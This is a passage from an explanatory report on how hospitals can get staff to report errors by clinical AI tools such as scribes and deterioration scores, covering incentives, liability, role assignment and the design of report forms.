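NHS Employers' *Protections against experiencing detriment due to exception reporting* (2025) gives examples of what that last rule covers. They include disciplinary action, but also less obvious retaliation, such as a supervisor's hints about consequences, closer scrutiny of a doctor's work, and leaving a doctor out of informal team discussions. Doctors can file a special report about such treatment. Guardians must also check for it by surveying doctors, and include the results in their quarterly reports.

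The protections have weak points. In a department with ten or fewer doctors, a supervisor could guess who filed an unnamed report, and NHS Employers tells employers to take extra care in such departments. The fines are small, and NHS England's *4 February* (2026), a letter to hospital trusts, says that fines for poor access are levied internally and spent on the trust's own trainees, which makes them more of an internal transfer than a loss.

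It is too early to know whether the changes have worked. The BMA says the formal national evaluation will start in February 2028. If reports rise, it may be partly because doctors receive pay or time off for the hours they report. A doctor who files an AI exception report gets neither, so better confidentiality alone might do less to increase AI reports.

### Attempts to raise reporting

Studies that test ways to increase reporting are smaller than the surveys of why people don't report. Ward, Ní Shé and colleagues (2019), in *The co-design, implementation and evaluation of a serious board game*, tried a discussion game with 101 junior doctors at two Irish teaching hospitals. Small groups discussed stories based on real incidents and voted on what staff should report. About 98% supported reporting every safety concern.

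Before and after the game, the researchers asked doctors about incidents in the previous week. At one hospital, the share of witnessed incidents that doctors said they had reported rose from 9 of 41 (22%) to 14 of 29 (48%). At the other, it rose from 13 of 47 (28%) to 7 of 18 (39%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study had no comparison group, and some of the doctors who answered afterwards may not have played.

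The interns also used "reported" loosely. Of the four at the first hospital who said they had reported an incident, three had told a nurse and one had used the formal system. At the second hospital, only three of 20 had filed a form themselves. The game may have encouraged people to talk to colleagues without producing many reports that a safety office could use, much as team training did for the heart surgery staff in Montgomery's review.

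The doctors in both hospitals already felt fairly safe in their teams, with average psychological safety scores of 5.5 and 5.2 out of 7. Yet they filed less than 4% of incident reports at either one. Many thought reporting was a nurse's job, and one believed the forms "just end up in a shredder". Some nurses had threatened to file a report when a doctor did not answer a page, so doctors saw the system as a weapon. The researchers had also planned to persuade senior doctors to respond better to concerns, but only eight of the 240 consultants at the first hospital came to the workshop.

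*Developing the 'gripes' tool for junior doctors to report concerns* (Carr, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple online form that a hospital trust in the English Midlands gave its 700 to 800 junior doctors. They could use it to report any concern, including ones too minor for an incident report, and could stay anonymous or leave an email address for a reply. A doctor with time set aside for the project read the reports every day, fixed what was possible and passed on the rest with the help of the trust's safety director and an analyst.

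The trust received 111 concerns in three months, some about problems it had not known of, such as several temporary doctors having no access to electronic prescribing. Four of the concerns should have been incident reports, and staff had already filed all four that way, so the new form does not seem to have drawn reports away from the old one. The pilot had no earlier period to compare with, so it shows that doctors used the form but not how much the form raised reporting overall.

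Personal contact seems to have mattered a great deal. Of the 111 concerns, 83 came from the site where the project doctor worked, and the rest came from the other two sites. One participant said a friend was impressed because she got "a real response from a real person". After a relaunch in December 2015, the tool brought in 56 concerns in about four months, or roughly 14 a month, down from 37 a month during the pilot. Doctors may have lost interest, or the trust may already have fixed the easiest problems.

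Those replies took a lot of work. The people running the pilot did much of it in their own time, and they thought the safety director's involvement was unsustainable. Some complaints about computers had no quick fix, and one stakeholder dreaded having to tell doctors that "there is not a lot we can do about it". Hospitals will often face the same problem with AI faults that only the vendor can fix.

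Evidence for other measures is weaker. In Archer's review, feedback was the most commonly mentioned factor that encouraged reporting (29 mentions), ahead of a policy of not punishing reporters (22), anonymity or confidentiality (16) and simpler reporting (15). But the review left out studies that tested such changes, so these counts show only what the research associates with reporting. Junior doctors told Carr and colleagues that leaving a name off a report does little for anonymity if only one junior doctor works on the ward.

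Good-catch programmes, like the awards at the University of Kansas Health System, address a gap in near-miss reporting, since little or no harm to the patient was the most common reason for not reporting in Archer's incident category (40 of 92 mentions). But prizes can also encourage unnecessary reports, so a hospital that offers them should count the problems it finds and fixes as well as the reports it receives.

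### Aviation and blood transfusion

Many medical schemes borrow from the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Its analysts can phone a reporter for more details before removing anything that identifies the person. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

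The scheme is confidential rather than anonymous, which matters for AI. If a nurse reports anonymously that "the scribe got a dose wrong", nobody can ask her which version she was using or what the patient said. If the hospital keeps her name with a small team, the team can ask her, provided she trusts them not to tell her manager. Aviation also gives reporters a personal reason to file, as NHS exception reporting does. Hospital staff rarely get one, beyond the hope that the problem will stop.

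Since 1996, UK hospitals have reported blood transfusion reactions and mistakes to a narrower, confidential national scheme called Serious Hazards of Transfusion. The scheme tells hospitals which events to report, and many hospitals have transfusion specialists who help collect the reports. This avoids much of the confusion that the Japanese doctors described.

One of the events is a rare lung injury that antibodies in donated plasma can cause. A single hospital sees too few cases to find a pattern, but the pooled reports pointed to plasma from women, who can develop these antibodies during pregnancy. From 2003, UK blood services began to use mainly male donors for plasma, and cases fell. A faulty AI scribe is a similar problem because many hospitals use the same product and each may see only a few of its errors. However, an omission by the scribe may have no visible effect for months, whereas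 the lung injury makes a patient visibly ill within hours.

### What carries over to AI errors

The lesson that applies most clearly to clinical AI is that hospitals need to define what staff should report. In both US studies, hospitals missed most events because staff did not think of them as harm or as something to report. Staff are even less likely to see an AI draft that a doctor corrected before signing as harm or as reportable. If they were told to report "AI safety incidents", they would probably leave out most of these corrections, so a hospital has to name the kinds of errors it wants reported, such as a missing symptom or an invented examination.

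Archer and colleagues found that staff are less likely to report incidents that happen often, because everyone already knows about them. Hospitals will have to work against this habit with AI, even if it makes some sense elsewhere, because recurring errors are the ones they most need to count. If every doctor on a ward knows that an AI scribe drops medication changes but nobody reports it, the people who could fix it may still think it is rare.

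A hospital may receive too many reports to answer each one personally. Suppose its AI scribe drafts 1,000 notes a day and leaves something out of 18% of them, as in the Davis pilot. If staff report 5% of those 180 faulty notes, the hospital gets nine reports a day, or 270 a month. The gripes team received about 37 a month and struggled to keep up. The hospital could group reports of the same fault and tell everyone at once what it has done about them, although some staff will miss getting an individual reply.

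Reviewing medical records exposed missing reports in the US studies, but this method works poorly for AI scribes. The inspector general's reviewers could find harm in the records because staff had mostly written down what happened. If a scribe leaves a symptom out of the record, a reviewer will miss the omission too, and the hospital will seem to be catching more errors than it is. To find these omissions, a hospital has to compare a sample of notes with recordings of the visits, or ask patients what they said.

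Sending reports to someone other than the supervisor should help with AI too, especially when the supervisor signed the faulty note. But the NHS could have human resources handle reports about doctors' hours because an administrator can check those hours against a rota. Checking whether an AI note is wrong takes clinical knowledge, and fixing the tool takes authority over the software. A hospital has to decide who has both before it can tell staff where to send their reports.

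## Who is responsible for which part of an AI error

A doctor can tell that an AI note is wrong but usually cannot change the scribe, while the IT manager who could switch it off does not know what the patient said. A hospital might call both of them "responsible" for the scribe. The word can mean at least four things:

- having a task, such as reading each draft before signing it
- having the authority to act, such as switching the scribe off
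- answering for the result, which includes explaining to patients and colleagues what went wrong
- being legally liable, so that a court can make the person or their employer pay for the harm.

A person can have one kind of responsibility for an error without the others. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) points out that someone can be morally accountable for harm without being legally liable, and vice versa.

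Confusing these meanings of "responsible" can keep staff from reporting errors. Suppose a hospital tells its doctors that they are "responsible for all AI output", meaning only that they must read the drafts. A doctor who takes this to mean she is liable for every error has a reason not to report one, since the report would look like a confession. A nurse may conclude that the errors are for the doctors to deal with. The safety office may assume that the doctors are pressing the supplier for a fix, though the doctors have no authority to do so.

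The evidence that this happens is indirect. In a small survey described in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, respondents warned that health professionals may not know that they, not the developer, remain responsible for using AI. One respondent thought the hospital should be responsible, and others noted that staff often do not choose the tools. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, has a similar worry and describes clinical tools that nurses have to use but neither helped to develop nor govern (Hagland, 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*).

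### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the blamed person similarly protects the system and the company that made it.

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the law. A liability sink is a person who absorbs legal blame for a system's failure, as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Tom Lawton runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, and his conflict-of-interest statement lists him as "a potential liability sink".

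Their example is a tool that recommends starting a diabetic patient on insulin. The clinician can accept the recommendation or override it. She may not know that the tool is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its advice may make her doubt her own judgement. Even so, NHS guidance requires a health professional to make the final decision, and warns that she may be legally accountable for it.

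Lawton and colleagues compare the clinician to the driver of a self-driving car. In many Tesla collisions, the Autopilot software gave up control less than a second before the impact, yet they think a UK driver would probably still be liable. The comparison makes the clinician seem more helpless than she is, since she normally has more than a second to question a recommendation. It fits better when a clinic's schedule leaves her no time to do so.

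The law also makes the clinician the easiest person to sue, as Lawton and colleagues explain for England and Wales in 2024. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's negligence, so the hospital usually pays, but only after the patient has shown that the clinician was negligent. A patient who sued the software company would have to identify and prove a defect in an opaque product. Software supplied without hardware did not seem to count as a product under the main consumer protection law, and courts would judge any defect as of the date of supply, which leaves out later updates. A patient could also sue the hospital for its own failures, such as poor training, but that usually takes more evidence.

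Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, argue that a lawsuit can harm a clinician personally and professionally even if the hospital pays. The prospect of a lawsuit can also discourage reporting, because a doctor who expects a court to examine her conduct may not want to write down that she missed an error.

### The clinician's bind

The argument that this is unfair rests on a bind, which Smith and colleagues describe in roughly these steps:

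1. A hospital buys an AI tool because it can find things in the data that a clinician cannot.
2. The tool gives an answer without reasoning that the clinician can check.
3. When the answer differs from her own, she cannot tell whether the tool has made an error or found something she missed.
4. If she follows it and it is wrong, she is at fault for accepting bad advice. If she rejects it and it is right, she is at fault for ignoring good advice.

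A clinician could work out her own answer every time, but Habli and colleagues note that the tool would then add little. Lawton and colleagues consider having her decide first and then compare her answer with the tool's, but this helps only when the two agree.

Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, a clinician is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they disagree 220 times, and the tool is right in 135 of these and the clinician in 85. She would make fewer errors by always following the tool, but she would then give up a correct answer in 85 cases. A reviewer who sees only one of those cases will find that she had the right answer and abandoned it because of the tool.

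One solution would be to require tools to come with explanations of their output. Smith and colleagues concede that their argument would be weaker if clinicians could understand the tools, but they doubt that explanations can keep up as the systems grow more complex. The evidence on explanations is mixed. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 53 dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of the 53, these features helped people interpret the output or make accurate diagnoses, but in 22, some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely on the tool too much.

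Lawton and colleagues would rather have the tool predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests and heart attack risk than have it recommend insulin. The clinician and patient could then discuss the options. Smith and colleagues think that predictions calculated in an opaque way leave much the same problem, though perhaps a milder one. That seems right, because a clinician who cannot check a recommendation usually cannot check the prediction behind it either.

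The bind is much less severe with some tools than with others. A doctor checking an AI scribe's note was in the room, so she can spot an error if she has the time and remembers the conversation. A nurse looking at a risk score calculated from dozens of measurements has much less to check it against, though she may know something that is missing from the software's data. Habli and colleagues discuss an experimental system that recommends fluids and drugs for sepsis from 48 items in the patient's record. It might recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged, because some fluid losses never enter the record.

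### The case for keeping the clinician responsible

That patient's case is a good argument for leaving the decision with the clinician, since she is the one who can see him. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 27 raised accountability, and 13 of these held that the clinician remains responsible even when AI improves the work. Some based this on AI's current limits in reliability and explanation.

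Patients often want one identifiable person to be responsible too. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), a patient said of responsibility, "There has to be a physician behind it." A patient interviewed for *Indecision on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* thought responsibility stayed with whoever "is holding the knife in his hands". Making one person responsible also guards against everyone assuming that somebody else has checked.

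However, the fact that 13 studies take this position is not evidence that it keeps patients safe. Strong and colleagues found that researchers often discuss accountability but rarely test it. Two of the studies also report that vendors, developers and the people who design the workflow increasingly influence decisions that remain the clinician's responsibility. The doctors in the prostate study accepted responsibility but pointed out that they do not control how the tools work. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, while 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

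Smith and colleagues offer a test that helps divide responsibility. A person is responsible for a consequence only if she was free to act otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen it. A doctor who signs an AI scribe's note is free to edit it, and if she knows that scribes leave things out, she can foresee an omission. She should therefore be responsible for reading the note with reasonable care. She could not foresee that an overnight update would make the scribe drop medication changes, but the supplier could have tested for that, and the hospital could have asked for the results.

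A clinician's freedom to refuse an AI tool also depends on the hospital. Smith and colleagues imagine a clinician whose national health body has endorsed a tool, whose hospital has bought it, whose insurer expects her to use it and whose patient has asked for it. She can still refuse, but she would face some consequences.

The liability-sink argument is therefore stronger on who should be liable than on who should check. Clinicians can remain responsible for checking what they can, the hospital for choosing the tool and giving them time to check, and the supplier for how the tool behaves. Lawton and colleagues would probably accept this, since they want clinicians to keep the final decision but with real understanding and control.

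### How mock jurors assign blame

Few real lawsuits about medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked volunteers to judge hypothetical cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people. In one scenario, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient sued. When the scenario didn't mention AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. The share was half when an AI tool had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters when the tool had found it.

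In the version where both had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI was wrong when it reported no bleed cut the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right.

The number of times a radiologist reads a scan can also affect whether people blame him for an error. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about another malpractice case. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in his duty if he had read the scan once, but only 53% if he had read it twice, although the error was the same in both versions. A second reading takes longer, and the result does not show that it would catch more errors.

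Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested the bind more directly. Participants imagined judging a doctor whose patient with ovarian cancer came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

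| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Followed | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The article prints the "about 6.1" as 60.07, evidently a misprint. US adults and German physicians judged the same nonstandard dose more reasonable if the AI had recommended it. US adults also rated a doctor less favorably for giving the standard dose if the AI had advised against it. But when the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, all three groups gave statistically equivalent ratings to following the advice and rejecting it.

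All the averages are above the midpoint of 4, so participants did not generally condemn the doctor for either decision, which counts against the strongest version of the bind. Rejecting the AI still seems riskier for the doctor than following it, because rejecting it made her look worse in several comparisons and following it seldom did. That could lead clinicians to follow outputs they doubt, which would leave the hospital with fewer overrides to learn from.

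These experiments used short written cases, and participants did not deliberate with other jurors. Tacconelli and colleagues tested only one cancer scenario, in 2023 and 2024, with physicians from four academic hospitals. *From Assistance to Autonomy* reports surveys in which the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often blame developers and institutions.

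None of the experiments tested whether reporting an AI error makes a clinician look better or worse in court. The result on error rates suggests one way reports could protect staff. If staff report a tool's errors and the hospital then checks a sample of the tool's outputs, a clinician who missed an error or overrode the tool could show how often it was wrong.

### Hold-harmless clauses and shared responsibility

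Contracts determine how much of the cost of an AI error a hospital can pass on to the supplier. In a hold-harmless clause, one party agrees not to hold the other liable for certain losses. Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health told Healthcare Innovation that suppliers of electronic health records typically have such a clause, which leaves the liability with the hospital and its clinicians. He sees a similar pattern with AI, as US states pass rules that put the burden on healthcare providers.

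Ratwani works for a hospital group, which would benefit from moving some of this risk to suppliers. But Lawton and colleagues describe a similar problem in England. If a court finds a clinician negligent, she can in principle ask the software company to contribute to the compensation. She would have to show that the company was also liable, and its contract may exclude such claims.

The clause can also weaken the supplier's reason to fix a fault. Suppose a fault will lead to £1 million in compensation and would cost £200,000 to fix. If the hospital pays all the compensation, the supplier saves money by doing nothing. If the supplier pays 30%, or £300,000, fixing the fault is cheaper. This example leaves out the customers a supplier might lose by ignoring a dangerous fault.

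Ratwani wants a shared responsibility model in which everyone who contributes to a safety problem is accountable for it. In practice, the hospital's contract with the supplier would have to make the supplier bear some of the cost of faults that only the supplier can prevent, such as a bad update. It would also need to require the supplier to warn the hospital of updates, provide access to the logs that show what the tool did, and respond to serious errors by a deadline. Without the logs, the hospital may be unable to prove that the supplier caused an error.

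A supplier that shares liability for errors may raise its prices or blame every error on the user for not checking. Lawton and colleagues mention a proposal, not yet adopted when they wrote, for clinicians and software companies to pay into a common insurance scheme, which might avoid some disputes over blame.

### Who should do what

A hospital can divide up tasks and authority without waiting for better contracts. Only six of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed proposed frameworks covering roles, escalation and regulatory requirements. The table below shows one possible division, which nobody has tested as a whole.

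| Role | Duty | Authority | Cover out of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Check the output as agreed, protect the patient and report the error | Override the output for that patient | Whoever takes over the patient's care |
| Shift lead | Find out whether other patients are at risk and call for help | Stop using the tool on the ward | Nurse in charge of the night shift |
| Tool owner | Monitor the tool and answer for its performance | Restrict, suspend or restart it across the hospital | Site manager on duty, who can suspend it but not restart it |
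| Patient-safety team | Connect related reports and arrange a review | Obtain records and call an urgent meeting | On-call safety or risk manager |
| Clinical AI reviewer | Judge whether the output was wrong and who else it may have affected | Obtain the tool's logs and past outputs | On-call senior doctor, for urgent decisions about patients |
| IT | Keep the data flowing and preserve the logs | Disconnect the tool when the tool owner or site manager asks | On-call engineer |
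| Supplier | Warn of changes, investigate faults and fix them | Change its software after telling the hospital | Emergency line that accepts calls from the site manager |
| Executive | Provide staff and money, and settle disputes | Overrule a department or end the contract | On-call executive |

The site manager can suspend a tool but cannot restart it, because the two decisions need different knowledge. A reasonable suspicion is enough to suspend a tool, and someone has to be able to do that at night. Restarting it requires confirming that it works, which can usually wait until the tool owner arrives. Suspending a tool can also harm patients if it was catching things that staff would miss, so each tool needs a fallback, such as a paper chart.

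Duke Health already has something like the clinical AI reviewer. Nicoleta Economou told Healthcare Innovation that reviewers who know both medicine and AI examine some of Duke's safety events with the people accountable for each tool, but reach their own conclusions. Their independence matters because a tool owner who chose an AI scribe may be reluctant to find that it is unsafe. A small hospital could give one person several of the roles in the table, but the tool owner should not be the only reviewer.

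The table does not allocate legal liability, which depends on the law and the contract. A hospital should tell its tool owners this in writing. If they think they will be personally liable for every error, they have a reason to play down reports, and the hospital will have made them the liability sink in place of ward staff.

Official guidance supports parts of this division. In *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry coalition, ask hospitals to identify who is responsible for monitoring AI tools. The guidance also advises hospitals to discuss monitoring when they negotiate a contract, and to set up channels through which suppliers can announce updates and hospitals can report problems. It does not specify who may switch a tool off or who covers nights and weekends. The guidance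 is voluntary, but *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, suggests that it could help inform what courts treat as reasonable care.

In England, two NHS standards require makers of health software (DCB0129) and the organisations that use it (DCB0160) to each have a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who oversees the assessment of the software's risks to patients. A hospital therefore has a clinical counterpart at the supplier, which the US guidance does not require.

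The clinical safety officer's role differs somewhat from a tool owner's. The officer mainly works on the safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use, and may cover many systems. Habli and colleagues argue that a safety case written before a tool goes into use cannot stay current as the AI and the hospital change. A hospital with a clinical safety officer therefore still needs someone to monitor each tool from day to day and someone who can suspend it at any hour.

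### When a deterioration score goes silent

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI score that warns ward teams when a patient may be deteriorating. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how tools of this kind can draw on vital signs, nursing observations, laboratory trends and fluid balance, among other data. At 10 p.m. on a Tuesday, IT updates the laboratory system, which starts to send blood results under new codes. The score does not recognise the codes and treats the missing results as normal. Patients' scores fall, and the alerts stop.

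Nobody on a single ward is likely to notice that the alerts have stopped. Suppose the hospital has 24 wards, and alerts arrive at random, averaging one per ward over the eight hours of the night. A particular ward has about a 78% chance of getting no alert in the first two hours, so silence there is very weak evidence of a failure. Across the whole hospital, the expected number of alerts in that time is six, and the chance of none is about one in 400. Someone watching the hospital-wide count could therefore raise the alarm by midnight. If nobody is assigned to watch it, the failure will probably go unreported until a nurse becomes suspicious.

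At 2 a.m. a nurse sees that a patient is breathing fast and looks grey, but his score is low. **In the first hour**, she calls the doctor without waiting for anyone to explain the score. She tells the shift lead and files a short AI exception report. The shift lead phones two other wards, learns that neither has had an alert all night, and calls the site manager and the on-call engineer.

The site manager suspends the score and tells every ward to use its paper chart. Nurses begin with the patients they are most worried about. The engineer saves the logs and confirms that the laboratory feed changed at 10 p.m.

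The response could easily stall here. The engineer may see that results are still arriving and report that the feed is working. If only the tool owner can suspend the score, and he is asleep with no deputy, the site manager may wait until morning for fear of switching off a safety system without permission. Meanwhile, staff on the other wards will keep taking the silence as reassuring.

**During the first day**, the tool owner takes over from the site manager. IT corrects the codes in a test copy of the system, and the clinical AI reviewer reruns the score on everyone who was in the hospital overnight to list the patients who should have had an alert. Their doctors examine those still on the wards and contact any who have gone home. The patient-safety team opens an incident report and tells the nurse what she had found. The tool owner informs the executive and alerts the supplier, since other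 hospitals may be about to make the same change.

Finding the affected patients is the task most likely to have no owner. IT has the data but cannot judge who needs a doctor, the ward teams do not know which scores were wrong, and the safety team may be waiting for evidence of harm. IT might also repair the feed and quietly turn the score back on, so that alerts resume without anyone checking the patients whose earlier alerts never fired. To prevent this, the score should stay off until the tool owner has seen the test results and approved the restart.

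**Within the first month**, the hospital has to decide how to prevent a repeat. The hospital changed the feed, but the supplier built a score that treats missing results as normal, and each has grounds to blame the other. The executive can press the supplier to add a warning to the score when data are missing, and pay for an automatic alarm when the hospital-wide count of alerts drops too low. IT can agree not to change any feed that supplies an AI tool until the tool owner has tested the change.

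The last of these could stall because the laboratory system and the score have different owners, and neither may feel responsible for the connection between them. The executive should assign the connection to one of them by name. The hospital can then test the arrangement by having a night nurse report a pretend failure at 3 a.m. and timing how long the report takes to reach someone allowed to suspend the score.

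## How to design the reporting channel

A hospital should get more and better reports if it asks staff only for what they know, takes the rest from the software, and sends the result to someone who can use it. The night nurse who found the silent deterioration score could report only what she had seen, a grey, breathless patient with a low score. She might have given up on a form that required the software's name and version, or stayed with her patient and never filed one that took ten minutes.

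### Where staff can report

A hospital can put a flag inside the AI tool, add an AI field to its incident reporting system, or open an inbox for problems that are not safety events. The effort figures below are estimates.

| Route | Effort | Detail captured | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag inside the tool | Seconds | The exact output, if the software attaches it, but often little about what was wrong | Tool owner, supplier or both |
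| AI field in the incident system | Several minutes | A full account of the event, but only what the reporter knows about the tool | Patient-safety team |
| Issues inbox | A minute or two | Whatever the sender thinks to include | AI governance team |

The flag is the easiest to use, but the physicians in Dai's study still left only about nine comments per 1,000 visits in their scribe app. Staff who don't use the app can't use its flag either. A nurse who reads the signed note in the patient's record has no button to press, although she may be the one who heard what the patient said. The hospital could put the same button in the record, next to any text that AI drafted, but staff would still have nothing to flag when an alert fails to appear.

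MedStar Health took the second route, using an AI marker. Raj Ratwani called the marker "a weak solution" because staff often blame something other than the AI. "That's not going to catch a whole lot," he said, according to Healthcare Innovation. He still thinks a hospital needs some way for staff to report problems immediately. MedStar is working towards regular tests of its AI tools, similar to Leapfrog's test of decision-support software. Leapfrog is a US nonprofit that rates hospital safety.

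Ratwani's objection applies to any form that relies on the reporter to recognise AI. The form could instead show which AI tools were running on the ward or for that patient, and the safety team could check them later. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating AI that supports clinical decisions, similarly recommends that whenever harm follows an omission, the hospital should establish whether an AI system was active, even if nobody mentioned one. To do this, the hospital needs an up-to-date list of where every tool runs. Maintaining one is a lot of work for a system like Duke Health, with its 100-odd algorithms, and the list may not include AI built into a monitor.

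Duke is adding a flag to its incident system for safety events in which AI played a part, and it has opened an inbox where staff can send other issues to the AI governance team. The inbox suits problems such as an AI scribe's notes being so badly laid out that doctors spend half an hour tidying them. The layout puts no patient in danger, but tired doctors may start to skim the notes.

The drawback is that the reporter has to choose a route. A doctor who restores a missing symptom before signing may not know whether that is a safety event, and if she has to think about it for long, she may report nothing. Offering one form and letting the safety and governance teams sort the reports would spare her the decision. Healthcare Innovation gives no figures for how many reports either hospital receives, so it is too early to say which arrangement works better. Most hospitals will probably want all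 three routes, which should feed a single list so that nine flags, two emails and an incident report about the same fault end up together.

### A Medicare incentive to add an AI field

Some US clinicians now have a financial reason to add an AI field. Under the Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS), Medicare adjusts many clinicians' payments based on a score. In 2026, 15% of that score comes from "improvement activities", according to a guide from the company IntrinsiQ. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, added an improvement activity for 2026 called "Patient Safety in Use of Artificial Intelligence", which counts towards payments in 2028, according to its *2026 PFS Final Rule QCDR and Qualified Registries Fact Sheet*.

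According to MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*, clinicians must show that they have a new field for "AI-attributable events" in their safety reporting system, a protocol for identifying harm linked to AI tools, and one for preventing a repeat to get credit. The field should cover near misses as well as harm, and the protocols should "ideally" cover near misses too.

None of the three proofs includes a count of reports, so a practice could earn the credit with a field that nobody fills in. The word "attributable" also raises Ratwani's problem again, because reporters may think they must first decide that AI was to blame. CMS's definition of AI covers any electronic tool that supports clinical decisions, so nobody has to work out whether a simple risk calculator counts. But it might leave out an AI scribe, which writes notes and gives no advice. A practice can avoid that gap by naming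 scribes on its form.

The incentive is temporary. A November 2026 final rule ends traditional MIPS after the 2030 performance period, according to MDinteractive.

### What staff should report

AHRQ advises hospitals to define what counts as an AI-related safety event, and Digital Health Insights' *AI governance shortfalls among top patient safety risks for 2025* includes advice to teach staff what is reportable. Ward staff would find it hard to apply a definition based on cause, since even investigators with the logs can disagree about what caused an error.

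A simpler rule is to report any AI output that you corrected, doubted or could not explain. Staff can apply it without knowing anything about the software. A doctor who puts a missing symptom back into a draft has corrected it. A triage nurse who thinks a patient looks sicker than the software ranked them has doubted it, even if she followed the ranking. The nurse who took blood from the healthy London man could not explain the diabetes in his file. She did not know at first that AI had written it, so the rule should also cover record entries that make no sense and alerts that staff expected but did not get.

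If staff had to report everything they corrected, the hospital would get far too many reports. Physicians in the Davis pilot edited about 85% of their drafts, and many of those edits were presumably stylistic. The hospital could limit the rule to corrections that change a fact about the patient, such as a symptom, drug, dose, allergy, test result or diagnosis. Software can count the other edits by comparing the draft with the signed note.

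Even with that limit, staff will report only a fraction of what they correct. To better estimate how much they correct, the hospital could ask a few clinics to report every factual correction for one week after each update. That would be much less work than having everyone do it all year.

### What a useful report contains

Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) propose a list of fields for AI incident reports in *From model failure to system harm*. They have not tested the list in use. A nurse who had to type in every field would probably give up, but software can fill in most of them. The table shows one way to divide the fields between staff and software.

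| Field | What software can record | What a person must add |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Name, version and time of the output | Nothing |
| Intended use and setting | The tool's approved purpose, the ward | Whether staff were using it for something else |
| Input state | The recording or data the tool received | What it did not receive, such as how the patient looked |
| Output and uncertainty | The draft, score or alert, with any confidence rating | What was wrong with it |
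| User response | Whether the user accepted, edited or dismissed it | The reason, if it helps to explain the fault |
| Downstream action | Later orders, tests and referrals | Whether the output led to them |
| Severity | Nothing reliable at first | What happened, and what could have |
| Affected subgroup | Age, sex, language and similar details | Nothing, unless the record is wrong |
| Corrective action and recurrence | Earlier reports of the same fault | What reviewers did about it |
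| Exposure denominator | How many outputs the tool produced in the period | Nothing |

The exposure denominator is the number of times the tool had a chance to go wrong. Eight reports about a tool that staff used 400 times are much more worrying than eight about one they used 40,000 times. Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out that national reports on AI devices usually lack this figure, so a rate can't be calculated. A hospital can calculate one because its own systems can count the uses.

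The AI tool's version is often hard to record. Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier from any of the three scribes they audited, so they could record only the notes' dates. A hospital in the same position should record the exact time of each output and get the supplier to disclose when it updated the tool. It could then at least tell whether the reports began after an update.

The report form needs separate fields for the AI's output and the user's response because a bad output does not always end up in the patient's record. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of an AI adviser in 16 Kenyan clinics, where reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters. Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final documentation and 48 did not. Recording only the recommendation would not show which ones reached the documentation, and recording only the final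 note would miss the 48 that did not.

The input is the field a hospital can most easily lose. If the AI scribe's supplier deletes recordings after a few days, filing a report has to stop the deletion of that visit's recording. Otherwise reviewers will have an incomplete note and no way to find out what the patient said.

Dictation could make the remaining fields quicker to fill in. *AI-Based Patient Safety Incident Reporting System for Nurses (SAFE-Nurse)* (Putri, Rachmawaty and Jafar, 2026) describes an Indonesian web application for reporting all kinds of incidents. The nurse dictates a report, one AI model transcribes it, and another tidies the account, suggests a category and checks whether the sequence of events is complete. The nurse then confirms the result. Six experts thought the system relevant and 17 prospective users found it clear, but the study did not test it on real incidents.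 The second model could leave something out, as a scribe does, so the hospital should keep the nurse's original words alongside the tidied version.

### Sorting the errors into types

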